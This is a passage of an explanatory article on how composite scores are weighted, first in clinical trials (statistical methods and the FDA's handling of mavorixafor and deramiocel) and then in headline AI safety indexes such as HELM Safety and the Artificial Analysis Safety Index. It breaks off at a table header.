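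A different rule gave gait one of the largest weights on the same data. That rule fits a model in which a single hidden severity score explains all ten items, then weights each item by how much it helps to predict that score. It gives more weight to an item that moves with the others, whereas GLS gives it less. Under both rules the weights are calculated from the data, but someone still has to choose the rule. Across eleven methods of analysis, the one-sided p-values for the lower dose of tilavonemab ranged from 0.23 to 1.00. None was significant, but in a trial with a borderline result, a range that wide could let an analyst reach significance by choosing the method.

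### Weights from pooled data

Läuter's test, which Tamhane and Dmitrienko also describe, can use any weights that depend only on how the outcomes vary and correlate in the pooled data from all patients. The simplest version divides each outcome by its pooled standard deviation and adds up the results. If the outcomes are normally distributed, the test has exactly the intended false positive rate, even in small trials. The OLS and GLS tests only approximate that rate in small trials.

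This protection reduces power when the treatment has a large effect on only a few outcomes. Combining the groups mixes the treatment effect into the standard deviation, so an outcome with a large effect loses weight as if it were noisy. With groups of equal size, a difference of one within-group standard deviation becomes 0.89 standard deviations of the combined data, a difference of four becomes 1.79, and no difference can exceed 2. If only one outcome responds, the test's power therefore stays below 100% however large the effect is. OLS doesn't have this limit, because it measures the spread within each group. When all the outcomes respond about equally, the two tests have similar power.

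Yousefi's team also ignored treatment labels when they fitted their model to the rating scale. They expect little bias from fitting such a model to the trial it will score, but consider an independent dataset safer.

### Weights that maximise power

If a team knew the true effects, it could calculate the most powerful weights directly. *Power analysis to detect treatment effects in longitudinal clinical trials* derives them for Alzheimer's disease trials. They are proportional to

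V⁻¹δ

where δ lists the expected treatment effects and V contains the variances and covariances of the outcomes. If the outcomes are uncorrelated, each one's weight is its expected effect divided by its variance, so large effects and precise measurements both earn weight. GLS uses the same formula on standardised outcomes, with all the effects assumed equal.

The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether patients in one group tend to rank above those in the other, can also be weighted to maximize its power. *Optimal Weighted Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Test for Prioritized Outcomes* does this for trials in which some patients die before doctors can measure the main outcome, such as disability after a stroke. Patients who die get the worst ranks, which combines death and the later measurement in one endpoint. The paper also derives a formula for the test's power, checks it in simulations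 and applies the method to a stroke trial of oxygen therapy.

If a team takes the effects in these formulas from an earlier trial or from clinical judgement, the weights are prespecified, and a wrong guess reduces only the trial's power. If it takes them from the new trial's unblinded results and then runs the test on the same patients as though the weights had been fixed in advance, it has carried out the search described above.

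Teams can also plan for uncertainty about the effects. For the tuning parameter in the continuous-weighted win ratio, Li suggests listing the plausible patterns of treatment effect and choosing either the value that performs best on average or the one with the best worst-case result. Yousefi and colleagues recommend the second approach for choosing among tests. In their simulations, with 70 patients per group, the plain sum of the ten items had the most power when the treatment helped every item equally. When it helped only one item or one group of related items, separate tests corrected for multiple comparisons had more power.

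### Correcting for every weight at once

Nguyen Duc and Wolbers developed a test, based on the chi-bar-squared distribution, for a prespecified family of weights. Its cut-off covers the most favourable weights in the family, given the correlations in the data. Readers can therefore choose any weights in the family after seeing the results, and the test still controls the overall error rate.

Their simulations tested how often the 95% confidence intervals for all non-negative weights contained their true values at the same time. With ordinary, uncorrected intervals, this coverage was 88% to 89% for two overlapping event types, such as death and any non-fatal event, and 78% to 79% for three. The calculation for uncorrelated components predicts almost the same figures, 88% and 79%. Coverage fell to between 47% and 51% in simulations that treated each combination of events as a separate type,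 which gave five types. With the corrected intervals, coverage was 94% to 96% throughout.

The corrected intervals were 17% to 63% wider than ordinary ones when the only rule was that weights could not be negative, and 11% to 31% wider when the weights also had to follow an order of severity. Nguyen Duc and Wolbers calculated the sample size for a hypothetical stroke-prevention trial with 90% power. The ordinary composite of heart attack, stroke and death needed 700 patients per group. Covering every set of weights in which death counts at least as much as stroke, and stroke at least as much as heart attack, required 910 per group.

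A narrower family of weights can require almost no extra patients. In published estimates of healthy life lost, a stroke counts as 0.62 of a death for a 50-year-old and 0.70 for a 70-year-old, and a heart attack counts as 0.40 and 0.53. Covering the weights for ages 50, 60 and 70 and all mixtures of them took only 685 patients per group, fewer than the unweighted analysis. This is partly because these weights count heart attacks least, and the assumed effect on heart attacks was the smallest.

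The method can also show how much a conclusion depends on the weights. In a typhoid trial, acute treatment failure or death occurred in 1 of 92 patients on gatifloxacin and 20 of 77 on cefixime. Relapse occurred in 2 and 6 patients, respectively. Gatifloxacin was significantly better whenever acute failure or death had more than 10% of the total weight. Hardly anyone would give it less, so in this trial there was no need to agree on an exact weight.

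### Learning the weights on some patients and testing them on others

The team can also split the patients in two, find the best weights in one half, and test them in the other. The ordinary cut-off is valid because the weights are fixed before the second half is analysed. But a test that would have 80% power with all the patients has only about 51% with half of them, which is a serious loss in a rare disease.

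Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *A CV-TMLE global test approach to improve power*, reduce the loss by letting every patient serve in both roles:

1. Divide the patients at random into ten groups.
2. Set one group aside, and use the other nine to find the non-negative weights that give the largest ratio of effect to standard error.
3. Apply those weights to the group set aside, and estimate the treatment effect there.
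4. Repeat this for each group in turn, and average the ten estimates.

The estimates also adjust for patient characteristics such as age, which reduces noise. Sharing patients in this way brings back part of the original problem. If the treatment does nothing, no set of weights is really best, so the learned weights follow chance and the error rate rises. Zhou's team therefore pull them back towards equal weights when the evidence is weak:

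final weights = (1 − s) × learned weights + s × equal weights

Here s is the smaller of 1 and C × log(n) × p, where n is the number of patients, C is a constant and p is a p-value from the nine training groups, already adjusted for the search. With 60 patients and C = 2, any p above about 0.12 gives exactly equal weights, and a p of 0.01 moves the learned weights 8% of the way toward equal weights. The team must also fix C in advance. It was 0.25 in one of the paper's two simulation studies and 2 in the other.

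The first study simulated 1,000 trials for each pattern of effects, each with 50 patients and two outcomes. The table shows how often each method found a benefit. Effects are in standard deviations, and all three methods adjust for patient characteristics. Holm's method tests each outcome separately and corrects for multiple testing.

| True effects | Holm | O'Brien's OLS | Learned weights | Average weight on first outcome |
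|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.51 |
| 1.0 and 0 | 85.8% | 65.7% | 87.3% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 47.2% | 64.5% | 56.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 70.0% | 0.76 |

All three methods kept the error rate near 2.5%. Learned weights did much better than equal weights when only one outcome responded, and worse when both responded equally. In the equal case, the learned weights were right on average but varied from trial to trial, which reduced power by about eight percentage points. They beat Holm's method by only 1.5 and 3.2 points in the two uneven cases. Their main advantage is that they were never far behind the best method, which is useful to a team that cannot predict how the outcomes will respond.

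The second study imitated the idursulfase trial with 60 patients. Power was 60.2% with learned weights and 52.9% with O'Brien's rank test, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights, because the rank test did not adjust for patient characteristics. Adjustment alone can make a larger difference. In the first study, with a single strong effect, an unadjusted rank test had 47.8% power, compared with 65.7% for the adjusted OLS test.

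Zhou and colleagues also prove that if the true effects are so small that even a large trial can barely detect them, the final weights converge to equal weights and the method has the same power as equal weighting. The method gains power when effects are moderate and the trial is limited in size.

### Detecting an effect and measuring a benefit

All these corrections protect against false findings, but a test with the right error rate can still give the most weight to outcomes that matter little to patients. The formula for the most powerful weights accounts for the size of each effect and the noise in each measurement, but not for how important each outcome is to patients.

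Suppose the expected z-statistic in a trial is 0.5 for survival, because few patients die, and 2.5 for a walking test. If the two are uncorrelated, weighting walking five times as heavily as survival maximises power, at 72%. Equal weights give 56%, and weighting survival five times as heavily as walking gives only 16%. A sponsor who wants the trial to succeed has a reason to prefer the first set of weights, and so does a statistician told only to maximise power.

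The problem is worse when the treatment appears to worsen one of the outcomes. If z is 3 for walking and −2 for survival, the best non-negative weight for survival is zero. The composite then has a z of 3, which passes even the corrected cut-off of 2.35, while equal weights would give 0.71. This result is statistically correct, because the null hypothesis in such tests is that the treatment helps no outcome, and a treatment that helps people walk contradicts it even if more of them die. Nguyen Duc and Wolbers, whose method would let a team calculate the most powerful weights, say that weights should be chosen primarily on clinical grounds.

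Zhou and colleagues defend the approach for a narrower purpose. In a rare disease, they argue, it may be necessary to establish whether the drug has any benefit before claiming an effect on a particular symptom. Weights used only to detect a benefit need not express anybody's values. The defence is reasonable as long as nobody presents the estimated effect on the learned composite as the drug's overall benefit. The weights are unknown until the trial ends, and a second trial of the same drug would probably produce different ones, so the two estimates would measure different things.

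A team can separate the two purposes by planning further analyses of the components. With two outcomes, one valid procedure is to call an effect on an outcome significant only if both the combined test and that outcome's own test succeed. In the osteoarthritis trial, the combined test succeeded (p = 0.011), as did the test for physical function (p = 0.015), but the test for pain did not (p = 0.049). To estimate net benefit, the team still needs weights from patients or clinicians, set before the trial, that reflect how much each outcome matters. That estimate may be too imprecise to reach significance by itself, and harm on any component must count against the treatment.

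## Fixing the analysis plan, and what happens when it changes

Every correction for data-driven weights relies on trialists writing an analysis plan before they see the results and then following it. Trialists use several safeguards to let outsiders check whether this happened. Each safeguard prevents some kinds of tampering with a composite but not others.

| Safeguard, in order | Tampering it prevents | Tampering it leaves open |
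|---|---|---|
| Public registration: the team lists its outcomes in a public database | Dropping a component or swapping the main outcome unnoticed | Changing the weights, which a registry entry need not include |
| Protocol: the full description of how the trial will run | Redefining a component, such as which heart attacks count | Choosing between analyses that the protocol does not describe |
| Statistical analysis plan | Picking weights, tie margins or missing-data rules to suit the result | Reading vague wording in a convenient way |
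| Blinding: patients, doctors and analysts do not know who received what | Steering subjective components, or changes to the plan, towards one group | Guessing the treatment from its side effects |
| Independent adjudication: blinded outside experts decide whether each event meets the definition | Judging borderline events differently in the two groups | Failing to send an event to the experts at all |
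| Database lock: the team closes the data to further edits | Correcting or removing records once the result is known | Writing a new exclusion rule just before the lock |
| Unblinding: the analysts receive the treatment codes | Fitting the plan to known differences, if the codes come last | Running extra analyses afterwards |
| Reporting against the plan | Presenting a changed analysis as the original one | Any change that no reader checks for |

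Adjudication matters more when a composite endpoint is weighted, because an expert who grades a stroke as disabling or brief in effect chooses its weight.

### The FDA's case against rescuing a failed trial

In its guidance on multiple endpoints, the FDA works out the risk of testing endpoints separately. If a drug does nothing and each of k independent endpoints has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

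1 − 0.95ᵏ

This comes to about 10% for two endpoints, 14% for three and 40% for ten. These figures count false differences in either direction, so the 40% is higher than the 22% for false findings of benefit alone.

A team that plans ten tests can correct for them, most simply by requiring p < 0.005 on each. If a sponsor chooses an analysis after a trial fails, no such correction is possible, because nobody else knows how many analyses the sponsor tried. Post hoc weights have the same problem. The FDA adds that wanting a success can influence the choice. It therefore treats such analyses as a source of hypotheses for another trial and does not accept them alone as proof that a drug works.

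### Stating what the trial will estimate

A plan can fix the components, the weights and the test without specifying how to handle a patient who stops treatment or starts another drug. ICH E9(R1), a 2019 addendum to the international statistical guideline for trials, addresses this problem. Under the addendum, teams should define their estimand by stating the treatments, the patients, the outcome variable, the summary measure (such as a difference in averages) and how they will handle "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment starts that affect what an outcome means or whether it exists.

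Suppose a patient in a trial of arm strength starts taking a prohibited drug in the third month. The team could still use the patient's later scores, to estimate the effect of being assigned to a treatment regardless of what else patients take. It could discard those scores and estimate what they would have been without the drug. Or it could count taking the drug as a bad outcome in itself, which the addendum calls a composite strategy.

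These choices address different questions, and the last also sets a weight. A team that gives everyone who drops out the worst score in the trial has decided how bad dropping out is, even if the plan lists the rule under "missing data".

### How often reports depart from the plan

Many leading medical journals have required trials to be registered as a condition of publication since 2005, so outsiders can compare what a team promised with what it reported. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) found 147 adequately registered trials among 323 articles. The registered and published primary outcomes differed in 46 of the 147 (31%). Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the difference in 23 of these 46, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

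The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre, checked all the trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It accepted changes that the authors declared, but still judged that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that needed correction. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of planned secondary outcomes, and each added about five new outcomes without declaring them.

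The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, that authors may report secondary outcomes in later papers, and that readers can look up the registry entries themselves.

The first objection has some merit, since an old registry entry may differ from a later protocol that the team finished before unblinding. COMPare used protocols where it could, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public one from before the trial began. Its 87% figure therefore measures undeclared differences, many of them minor, and not misconduct. The third objection is weaker, because most readers will never know about a change if they have to look up the plan to discover it.

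A later meta-analysis by the TARG Meta-Research Group (2023) estimated that about a third of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, with wide variation between samples. These audits compare outcomes, so they would miss a team that kept every component of a composite and changed only the weights.

### Mavorixafor: a method the FDA had recommended

Regulators themselves sometimes set aside a planned analysis. Mavorixafor is a drug for WHIM syndrome, a rare immune disorder that causes repeated infections and, in some patients, warts. Its main trial randomised 31 patients to the drug or placebo for a year. According to the FDA case study, treated patients spent 15.0 hours a day above a threshold count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, compared with 2.8 hours on placebo. But this was a laboratory measure, and the agency wanted evidence that patients were healthier.

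That evidence had to come from a secondary endpoint that combined infections and warts. The company planned to rank patients on each component and add the ranks with equal weights. The drug had no apparent effect on warts, and the composite was not significant. The FDA then applied the win ratio, which it had recommended early in the drug's development, with infections ranked above warts. Treated patients won 174 pairs and lost 63, a win ratio of 2.76 with a published p-value of 0.00025.

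Infections decided 237 of the 238 pairs, and the other pair tied on both components, so warts decided none. The ranking had changed the weights from 50–50 to almost 100–0.

The published p-value also looks too small. The 31 patients formed 238 pairs, so the groups must have had 14 and 17 patients. A standard rank test on the same wins and losses gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but slightly above the 0.025 that the simplest correction for two analyses would require.

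The FDA used the win ratio after the planned analysis had failed, which normally makes an analysis post hoc. However, the agency had proposed the method, and settled the order of the components with the company, before any results existed. The clinical reasons for the order also did not depend on the data, since nearly all patients get infections, which can be life-threatening, and some never develop warts. The company could have avoided the problem by making the win ratio its planned analysis.

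### Deramiocel: a plan that changed after the last visit

Deramiocel is Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that weakens boys' muscles and eventually their hearts. The company first applied for approval based on HOPE-2, a trial that enrolled 20 of its planned 84 patients. According to FDA slides, Capricor changed the analysis plan and transformed the data after unblinding. The FDA rejected the application in July 2025, writing that the trial had failed on its planned primary endpoint. Capricor replied that the data did not meet the assumptions of the usual test and that the result was significant "when analyzed with appropriate statistical techniques", as reported in Fierce Biotech's *FDA misinterpreted efficacy data that prompted DMD rejection, Capricor claims*.

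The second application relied on HOPE-3, which randomised 106 patients to deramiocel or placebo for 12 months. A July briefing document from the FDA (2026) gives the history of the trial's analysis plan. The primary endpoint was the change in an upper-limb score, itself a composite that adds up points for shoulder, elbow and hand tasks. The main secondary endpoint was ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat.

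The last patient finished the blinded phase on 18 June 2025, and Capricor unblinded the data on 25 November. In between, the company wrote two new versions of the plan, the second dated the day before unblinding. The table shows the p-values under each version. The "adjusted" columns use special rules that affected two placebo patients.

| Version | Upper limb, all data | Upper limb, adjusted | Ejection fraction, all data | Ejection fraction, adjusted |
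|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (July 2022) | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 3.0 (November 2025) | 0.21 | 0.045 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| As submitted (February 2026) | – | 0.029 | – | 0.041 |

For the upper-limb score, the new endpoint and model alone only moved p from 0.24 to 0.21. The rules for handling the two placebo patients mattered much more. One left the trial because of an adverse event, apparently a life-threatening allergic reaction to the first placebo infusion, and the rules gave this patient the worst score of anyone in the trial at every later visit. The other took a prohibited medication and improved, and the rules removed the improved scores. Three patients on deramiocel also dropped out, but the recorded reason was withdrawal of consent, so the analysis assumed that they would have done as well as other treated patients.

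Version 2.0 also replaced the change in points with the percentage change, which altered the implicit weights. Losing one point is a 7.9% decline for a patient who started at 12.7 points, the lowest score in the treated group, but a 2.6% decline for one who started at 39. The new endpoint therefore counted the same loss about three times as heavily in the weakest patient as in the strongest. That weighting might be justified, but the FDA found no research on what a given percentage change means for patients.

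Version 3.0 ranked the changes in ejection fraction instead of averaging them. It also left out anyone without a measurement at 12 months, which removed six patients whom the original analysis would have included. The one patient on placebo had improved by almost 10 percentage points at six months, while three of the five on deramiocel had declined by 5 to 15 points.

Independent adjudication also broke down. The plan required two experts to read each heart scan, with a procedure for resolving disagreements. Because of a fault in transferring images, the second expert read only 62 of 82 patients' scans, and Capricor used the first expert's readings throughout. Where both experts read the scans, their 12-month results differed by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while the average decline over the year was less than one point in each group.

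Under the original plan, the upper-limb difference was 0.66 points in favour of deramiocel, with a confidence interval from −0.45 to 1.77. The trial therefore failed to show a benefit, but it did not rule out the 1.5-point benefit its designers had hoped to detect.

### Which plan should count?

Capricor argued that version 3.0 should govern because the company had finished it before unblinding, according to AJMC (2026). This defence is reasonable in principle, because people who really cannot tell the groups apart cannot adjust a plan to favour one of them. Weights from pooled data are safe for the same reason.

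The FDA doubted that Capricor's staff were still blind to which patients had received deramiocel. Allergic-type reactions occurred in 22 of 53 patients on deramiocel and 8 of 52 on placebo, so guessing that a patient with a reaction was on the drug would have been right 73% of the time. After the blinded phase, all patients could take deramiocel, and 11 from the placebo group then had their first reaction. Under the approved blinding plan, an outside contractor was also supposed to write the analysis plan, but Capricor wrote versions 2.0 and 3.0 itself. None of this proves that anyone used information about who was on the drug.

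A stronger objection is that Capricor did not follow version 3.0 either. Its submitted analysis of ejection fraction included a term that was not in the plan, and without that term the p-value was 0.09. Its upper-limb analysis included a variable for slow disease progression, even though the treated group had only one slow progressor and the company's rule was to omit any category with fewer than two patients in either group. These departures came after unblinding, so the defence of version 3.0 does not apply to them.

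The FDA's choice of version 1.1 is also open to criticism. The agency's own timeline shows that the worst-score rule for dropouts first appeared in version 1.7, in December 2023, 18 months before the last visit. Capricor had sent that version to the agency. In *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, Rao (2026) says that going back to version 1.1 seems "draconian" for a rare and devastating disease, and reports Capricor's complaint that the FDA received versions of the plan without objecting to the changes. The FDA says that version 2.0 ignored some of its earlier comments and that it did not receive version 3.0 before the application. The rule on prohibited medication appeared only in version 3.0.

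On 29 July 2026, the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 3 that the trial did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness for the heart condition. Rao reports that the advisers called the data fragile because statistical significance depended on how the analysis treated a few patients. The vote did not directly cover arm function.

The FDA's decision was due on 22 August, but the deadline moved to 22 November after Capricor submitted longer follow-up data (BioPharm International, 2026). On 20 November Capricor announced that the FDA had rejected deramiocel again. Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, quotes an unusual public statement in which the FDA alleged "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of the blinding procedures and after-the-fact changes to the analysis plan.

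*FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, defended the integrity of the data and said that both trials had met their primary endpoints. *A Letter That Never Arrived* (Corbit, 2026) reports that she also criticised the FDA for describing a regulatory letter that Capricor says it never received. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) counts the case among those that show the FDA's warnings are usually easy to see.

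### What makes an amendment credible

The FDA did accept one important change to HOPE-3. When Capricor moved manufacturing from Los Angeles to San Diego, it added a second group of patients, who received either the San Diego product or a placebo. The FDA added a term for the two groups to its own version of the original analysis. The reason for the change was unrelated to how patients were doing, and the FDA considered the products from the two sites equivalent.

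An amendment is most credible when its reason is new and comes from outside the trial's own results, such as a safety finding or another trial's data. Capricor said it decided to rank ejection fraction because of HOPE-2. But HOPE-2 ended in March 2020, more than two years before HOPE-3 began, and Capricor did not add the ranking to the HOPE-3 plan until the day before unblinding.

The people who change the analysis plan should have no way of working out who received which treatment. The timing of a change is only a rough guide to whether they could. A change made a month before unblinding may be harmless if the drug has no distinctive side effects, while one made a year earlier may be suspect if staff can already see which patients are reacting to the drug.

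A dated record held by a third party, such as a registry or regulator, lets outsiders check when the plan was fixed and when it changed. Rao advises sponsors to document a strong scientific justification for any major change and to seek the FDA's agreement, although the FDA can take more than six months to comment on a plan. She also suggests running the analysis as it was planned before the change. Publishing both analyses would show readers how much the change affected the result.

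A precisely worded analysis plan is easier to enforce. Reviewers could show that Capricor had broken its rule about small categories because the rule contained a number. A plan merely to "adjust for relevant patient characteristics" would have allowed either analysis. For a composite, the plan needs to include the weights or the full formula for them, as well as the rules for deaths, dropouts and missing components.

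Even a precise plan that everyone follows can contain poor weights. The equal weights for warts and infections in the mavorixafor trial were prespecified, and the FDA thought they hid a real benefit. A team that discovers such a mistake after unblinding can still report the planned result first, add the analysis it now prefers, labeled as post hoc, and test that analysis in another trial.

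## How headline AI safety scores are put together

A trial team usually writes its weights into a dated plan that outsiders can check. The nearest equivalent for an AI safety score is a methodology page or launch article, which the score's developers tend to publish with the first results. Readers can learn from it what the score combines and how, but seldom when the developers chose that method.

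### Plain averages

HELM Safety, which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2024, is a plain average of five benchmarks. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, put every result on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and take the mean. The components are:

- BBQ, multiple-choice questions that test for social bias
- SimpleSafetyTests, 100 plainly harmful requests
- HarmBench, harmful requests on subjects such as chemical weapons and misinformation
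- Anthropic Red Team, attacks from conversations in which testers tried to make a model misbehave
- XSTest, harmless requests that sound dangerous, mixed with harmful ones

Each of the five benchmarks has a weight of 20%. SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team all reward much the same behaviour, refusing harmful requests, so refusal gets at least 60% of the weight. Only XSTest penalises refusing harmless requests, which make up 250 of its 450 prompts. A model that answered every BBQ question correctly but refused every request in the other four benchmarks would score about 0.44 on XSTest and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.89.

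The version of a benchmark can affect a headline score as much as its weight does. HELM Safety sends the HarmBench requests to a model directly. Kaiyom and colleagues also added strings of text designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and scores fell by an average of 26% across nine models. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 0.913 to 0.625, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.849 to 0.765. With every weight still at 20%, using the harder version would have shifted the difference between their average scores by about 0.04 in GPT-4o mini's favour.

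The leaderboard's first edition covered 24 models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in first place, and version 1.17.0 covers 81. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's pages on *HarmBench*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team*, these three of the five components are now saturated. This means that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. The three components still have 60% of the stated weight, but their implicit weight in a comparison of leading models must be much smaller.

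The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, also uses a plain average for its Risk Index, but the six components are much less alike. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists them as answering risky virology questions, complying with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), being overconfident on hard academic questions, giving false answers under pressure, deceiving others in text-based scenarios, and doing harm in text adventure games. The index runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. When the index launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, which led the same organisation's capability rankings, came ninth. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

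All six components are scored in the same direction, so averaging them makes sense arithmetically, but it implies some odd trade-offs. A model could become 30 points more willing to answer risky virology questions and 30 points less overconfident about academic questions, and its index would not change. The overconfidence score also depends on ability. If a model always claims to be 90% sure and its accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 80 points to 40. The index then falls by almost seven points, although the model expresses no more uncertainty than before. None of the six tests is designed to penalise over-refusal.

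Equal weights are common in smaller projects too. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index that scores models from 0 to 100 on four dimensions, weights the dimensions equally and turns the result into a grade.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The July edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The indicators include published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and military use of AI. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and grade the company in each domain, using "discretionary weights", so each reviewer decides how much an indicator matters. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

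Some of the indicators are themselves composites, such as HELM Safety and a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, which are two of the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain. HELM Safety would make up just under 2% of a company's overall score if every indicator and every domain counted equally, but its actual weight depends on the unpublished judgments of seven people.

The published results are consistent with equal weights for the six domains, though other weights might fit them too. The scale is the American grade point system, in which a B− is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and a C 2.0. The overall letters round down, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ and OpenAI's 2.28 is a C. If the domain letters also round down, each stands for a range of averages. Equal weights would then put Anthropic between 2.55 and 2.90 and OpenAI between 2.10 and 2.45, and all nine published scores fall inside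 the ranges calculated this way. Weighting the domains by their number of indicators would put Anthropic at 2.68 or higher, just above its actual score.

Rounding down also makes the letters sensitive to small differences in score. OpenAI dropped from C+ in the previous edition to C, missing the higher grade by 0.02. If the overall score is the plain average of 42 grades (seven reviewers in six domains), raising about three of them by one step would have prevented the drop. Alibaba Cloud's letter is equal to or better than Z.ai's in every domain, but Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 to 0.87.

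For this edition, the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and kept 35 from the winter edition. A change in a company's grade between the two editions may therefore reflect the new indicators as well as the company's conduct.

### Balancing refusals against over-refusals

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched the newest headline safety score on 1 December 2026. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score draws on five evaluations, four public and one the company's own, which include harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. The score addresses over-refusal directly by combining the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. It uses a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals more weight. Artificial Analysis justifies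 the extra weight by the severity of the harms, which it limited to ones that almost everyone condemns.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs models with downloadable weights locally and without separate safety filters. It leaves the filters out to imitate a determined attacker, since anyone who downloads a model can do the same. The developer of a downloadable model therefore gets no credit for a safety filter supplied with the model.

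A weighted mean can be arithmetic, geometric or harmonic, and the choice determines how much a weak component lowers the score. For components x₁ to xₖ, with weights that add up to one, the three are:

- arithmetic mean = Σ wᵢxᵢ
- geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₖ^wₖ
- harmonic mean = 1 ÷ Σ(wᵢ/xᵢ)

The table applies them to four invented models, with a weight of two-thirds on refusing harmful requests and one-third on answering harmless ones.

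| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 99% | 50% | 82.7 | 78.8 | 74.6 |
| 50% | 99% | 66.3 | 62.8 | 59.9 |
| 100% | 0% | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |

By the arithmetic mean, a model that refuses half of all harmless requests beats one that does fairly well on both measures. The other two means reverse that order. The arithmetic mean also rates a model that refuses everything slightly above one that answers nearly all harmless requests but refuses only half of the harmful ones. With a geometric or harmonic mean, a zero on any component makes the whole score zero. (The harmonic formula would divide by zero, so developers define the result as zero.)

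The geometric and harmonic means also change the effect of the weights. With the arithmetic mean in this example, one extra point on refusals always adds as much to the score as two points on answers. In a geometric mean, the value of an extra point is proportional to wᵢ/xᵢ, and in a harmonic mean to wᵢ/xᵢ². For the model at 99% on refusals and 50% on answers, an extra point on either component adds about the same amount to the geometric mean. In the harmonic mean, a point on answering harmless requests adds nearly twice as much as a point on refusals, despite having half the stated weight, so the developer would gain most by improving the model's weakest result.

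The geometric mean's sensitivity to proportional changes is a drawback when a component is small or noisy. With five equally weighted components, raising one from 1% to 2% increases the overall score by 15%, the same as raising it from 50% to 100%. On a 100-question test, one lucky answer could raise a component from 1% to 2%.

The direction of the scale also matters. On an index where lower is safer, such as the Risk Index, a geometric mean would have the opposite effect from the one its designers wanted. Risk scores of 0 and 90 would have a geometric mean of 0, the best possible result, despite the terrible score of 90. The designers would have to subtract each risk score from 100 before combining the results.

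A stricter option lets one failure override everything else. Artificial Analysis does this in AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work that forms part of its capability index. A model earns partial credit for the objectives it completes, but breaking any "guardrail" reduces its score on that task to zero. The rule applies per task, so a model that breaks guardrails on some tasks can still make up for it on others.

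### When developers chose the weights

The table sets out who made the main choices in each score and what the public record shows about the timing.

| Score | Who chose the weights | Weights | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Stanford researchers | Equal for five benchmarks | They published the rule and the first results together |
| Risk Index | Center for AI Safety | Equal for six tests | It announced the rule and the leading model together |
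| AI Safety Index | Seven reviewers | Discretionary | Reviewers applied their weights while reading the evidence |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Artificial Analysis | More for refusals than for answers | It published the method and the first results together |

When a team publishes its scoring rule and results together, readers cannot tell which came first. The team may have fixed the rule months earlier without announcing it. Even with equal weights, a team could influence the ranking through its choice of components, but nothing in these records suggests that anyone did so.

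In HELM Safety, language models grade the answers on four of the five benchmarks, and Kaiyom and colleagues chose the graders partly after seeing initial runs fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often declined to grade offensive text and returned a usable grade for only 73% of one model's HarmBench answers. The team chose GPT-4o, which graded all of them, and Llama 3.1 405B, which graded 99.8%. The technical reason was sound, but both graders were also among the 24 ranked models, so the choice could have affected where those two models ranked.

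The weights in the AI Safety Index are post hoc, because reviewers decide how much each indicator matters while looking at each company's evidence. Averaging seven reviewers' grades limits any one person's influence, but the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of four As and three Fs.

Industry partners identified the harms of most concern for the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. The partners on the accompanying list of risks include NVIDIA and Microsoft, which also develop models. They helped decide which harms to cover, but the launch article does not credit them with setting the weights.

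### A capability index that changed repeatedly in 2026

The best public record of changing weights is for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures ability rather than safety. The index is a weighted average of tests in areas such as programming, science and office work. Its methodology page has a history of every version since January 2024, and Artificial Analysis announces the larger changes with reasons and new results.

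Version 4.0, in January 2026, gave 25% each to agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), coding, scientific reasoning and general knowledge. VentureBeat reported that this version replaced three tests that AI companies had often cited in their marketing with tests closer to paid work. The next table shows the percentage weights from June onwards, treating upgraded versions of a test as the same test.

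| Component | 4.1 (June) | 4.2 (September) | 4.3 (September) | 5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
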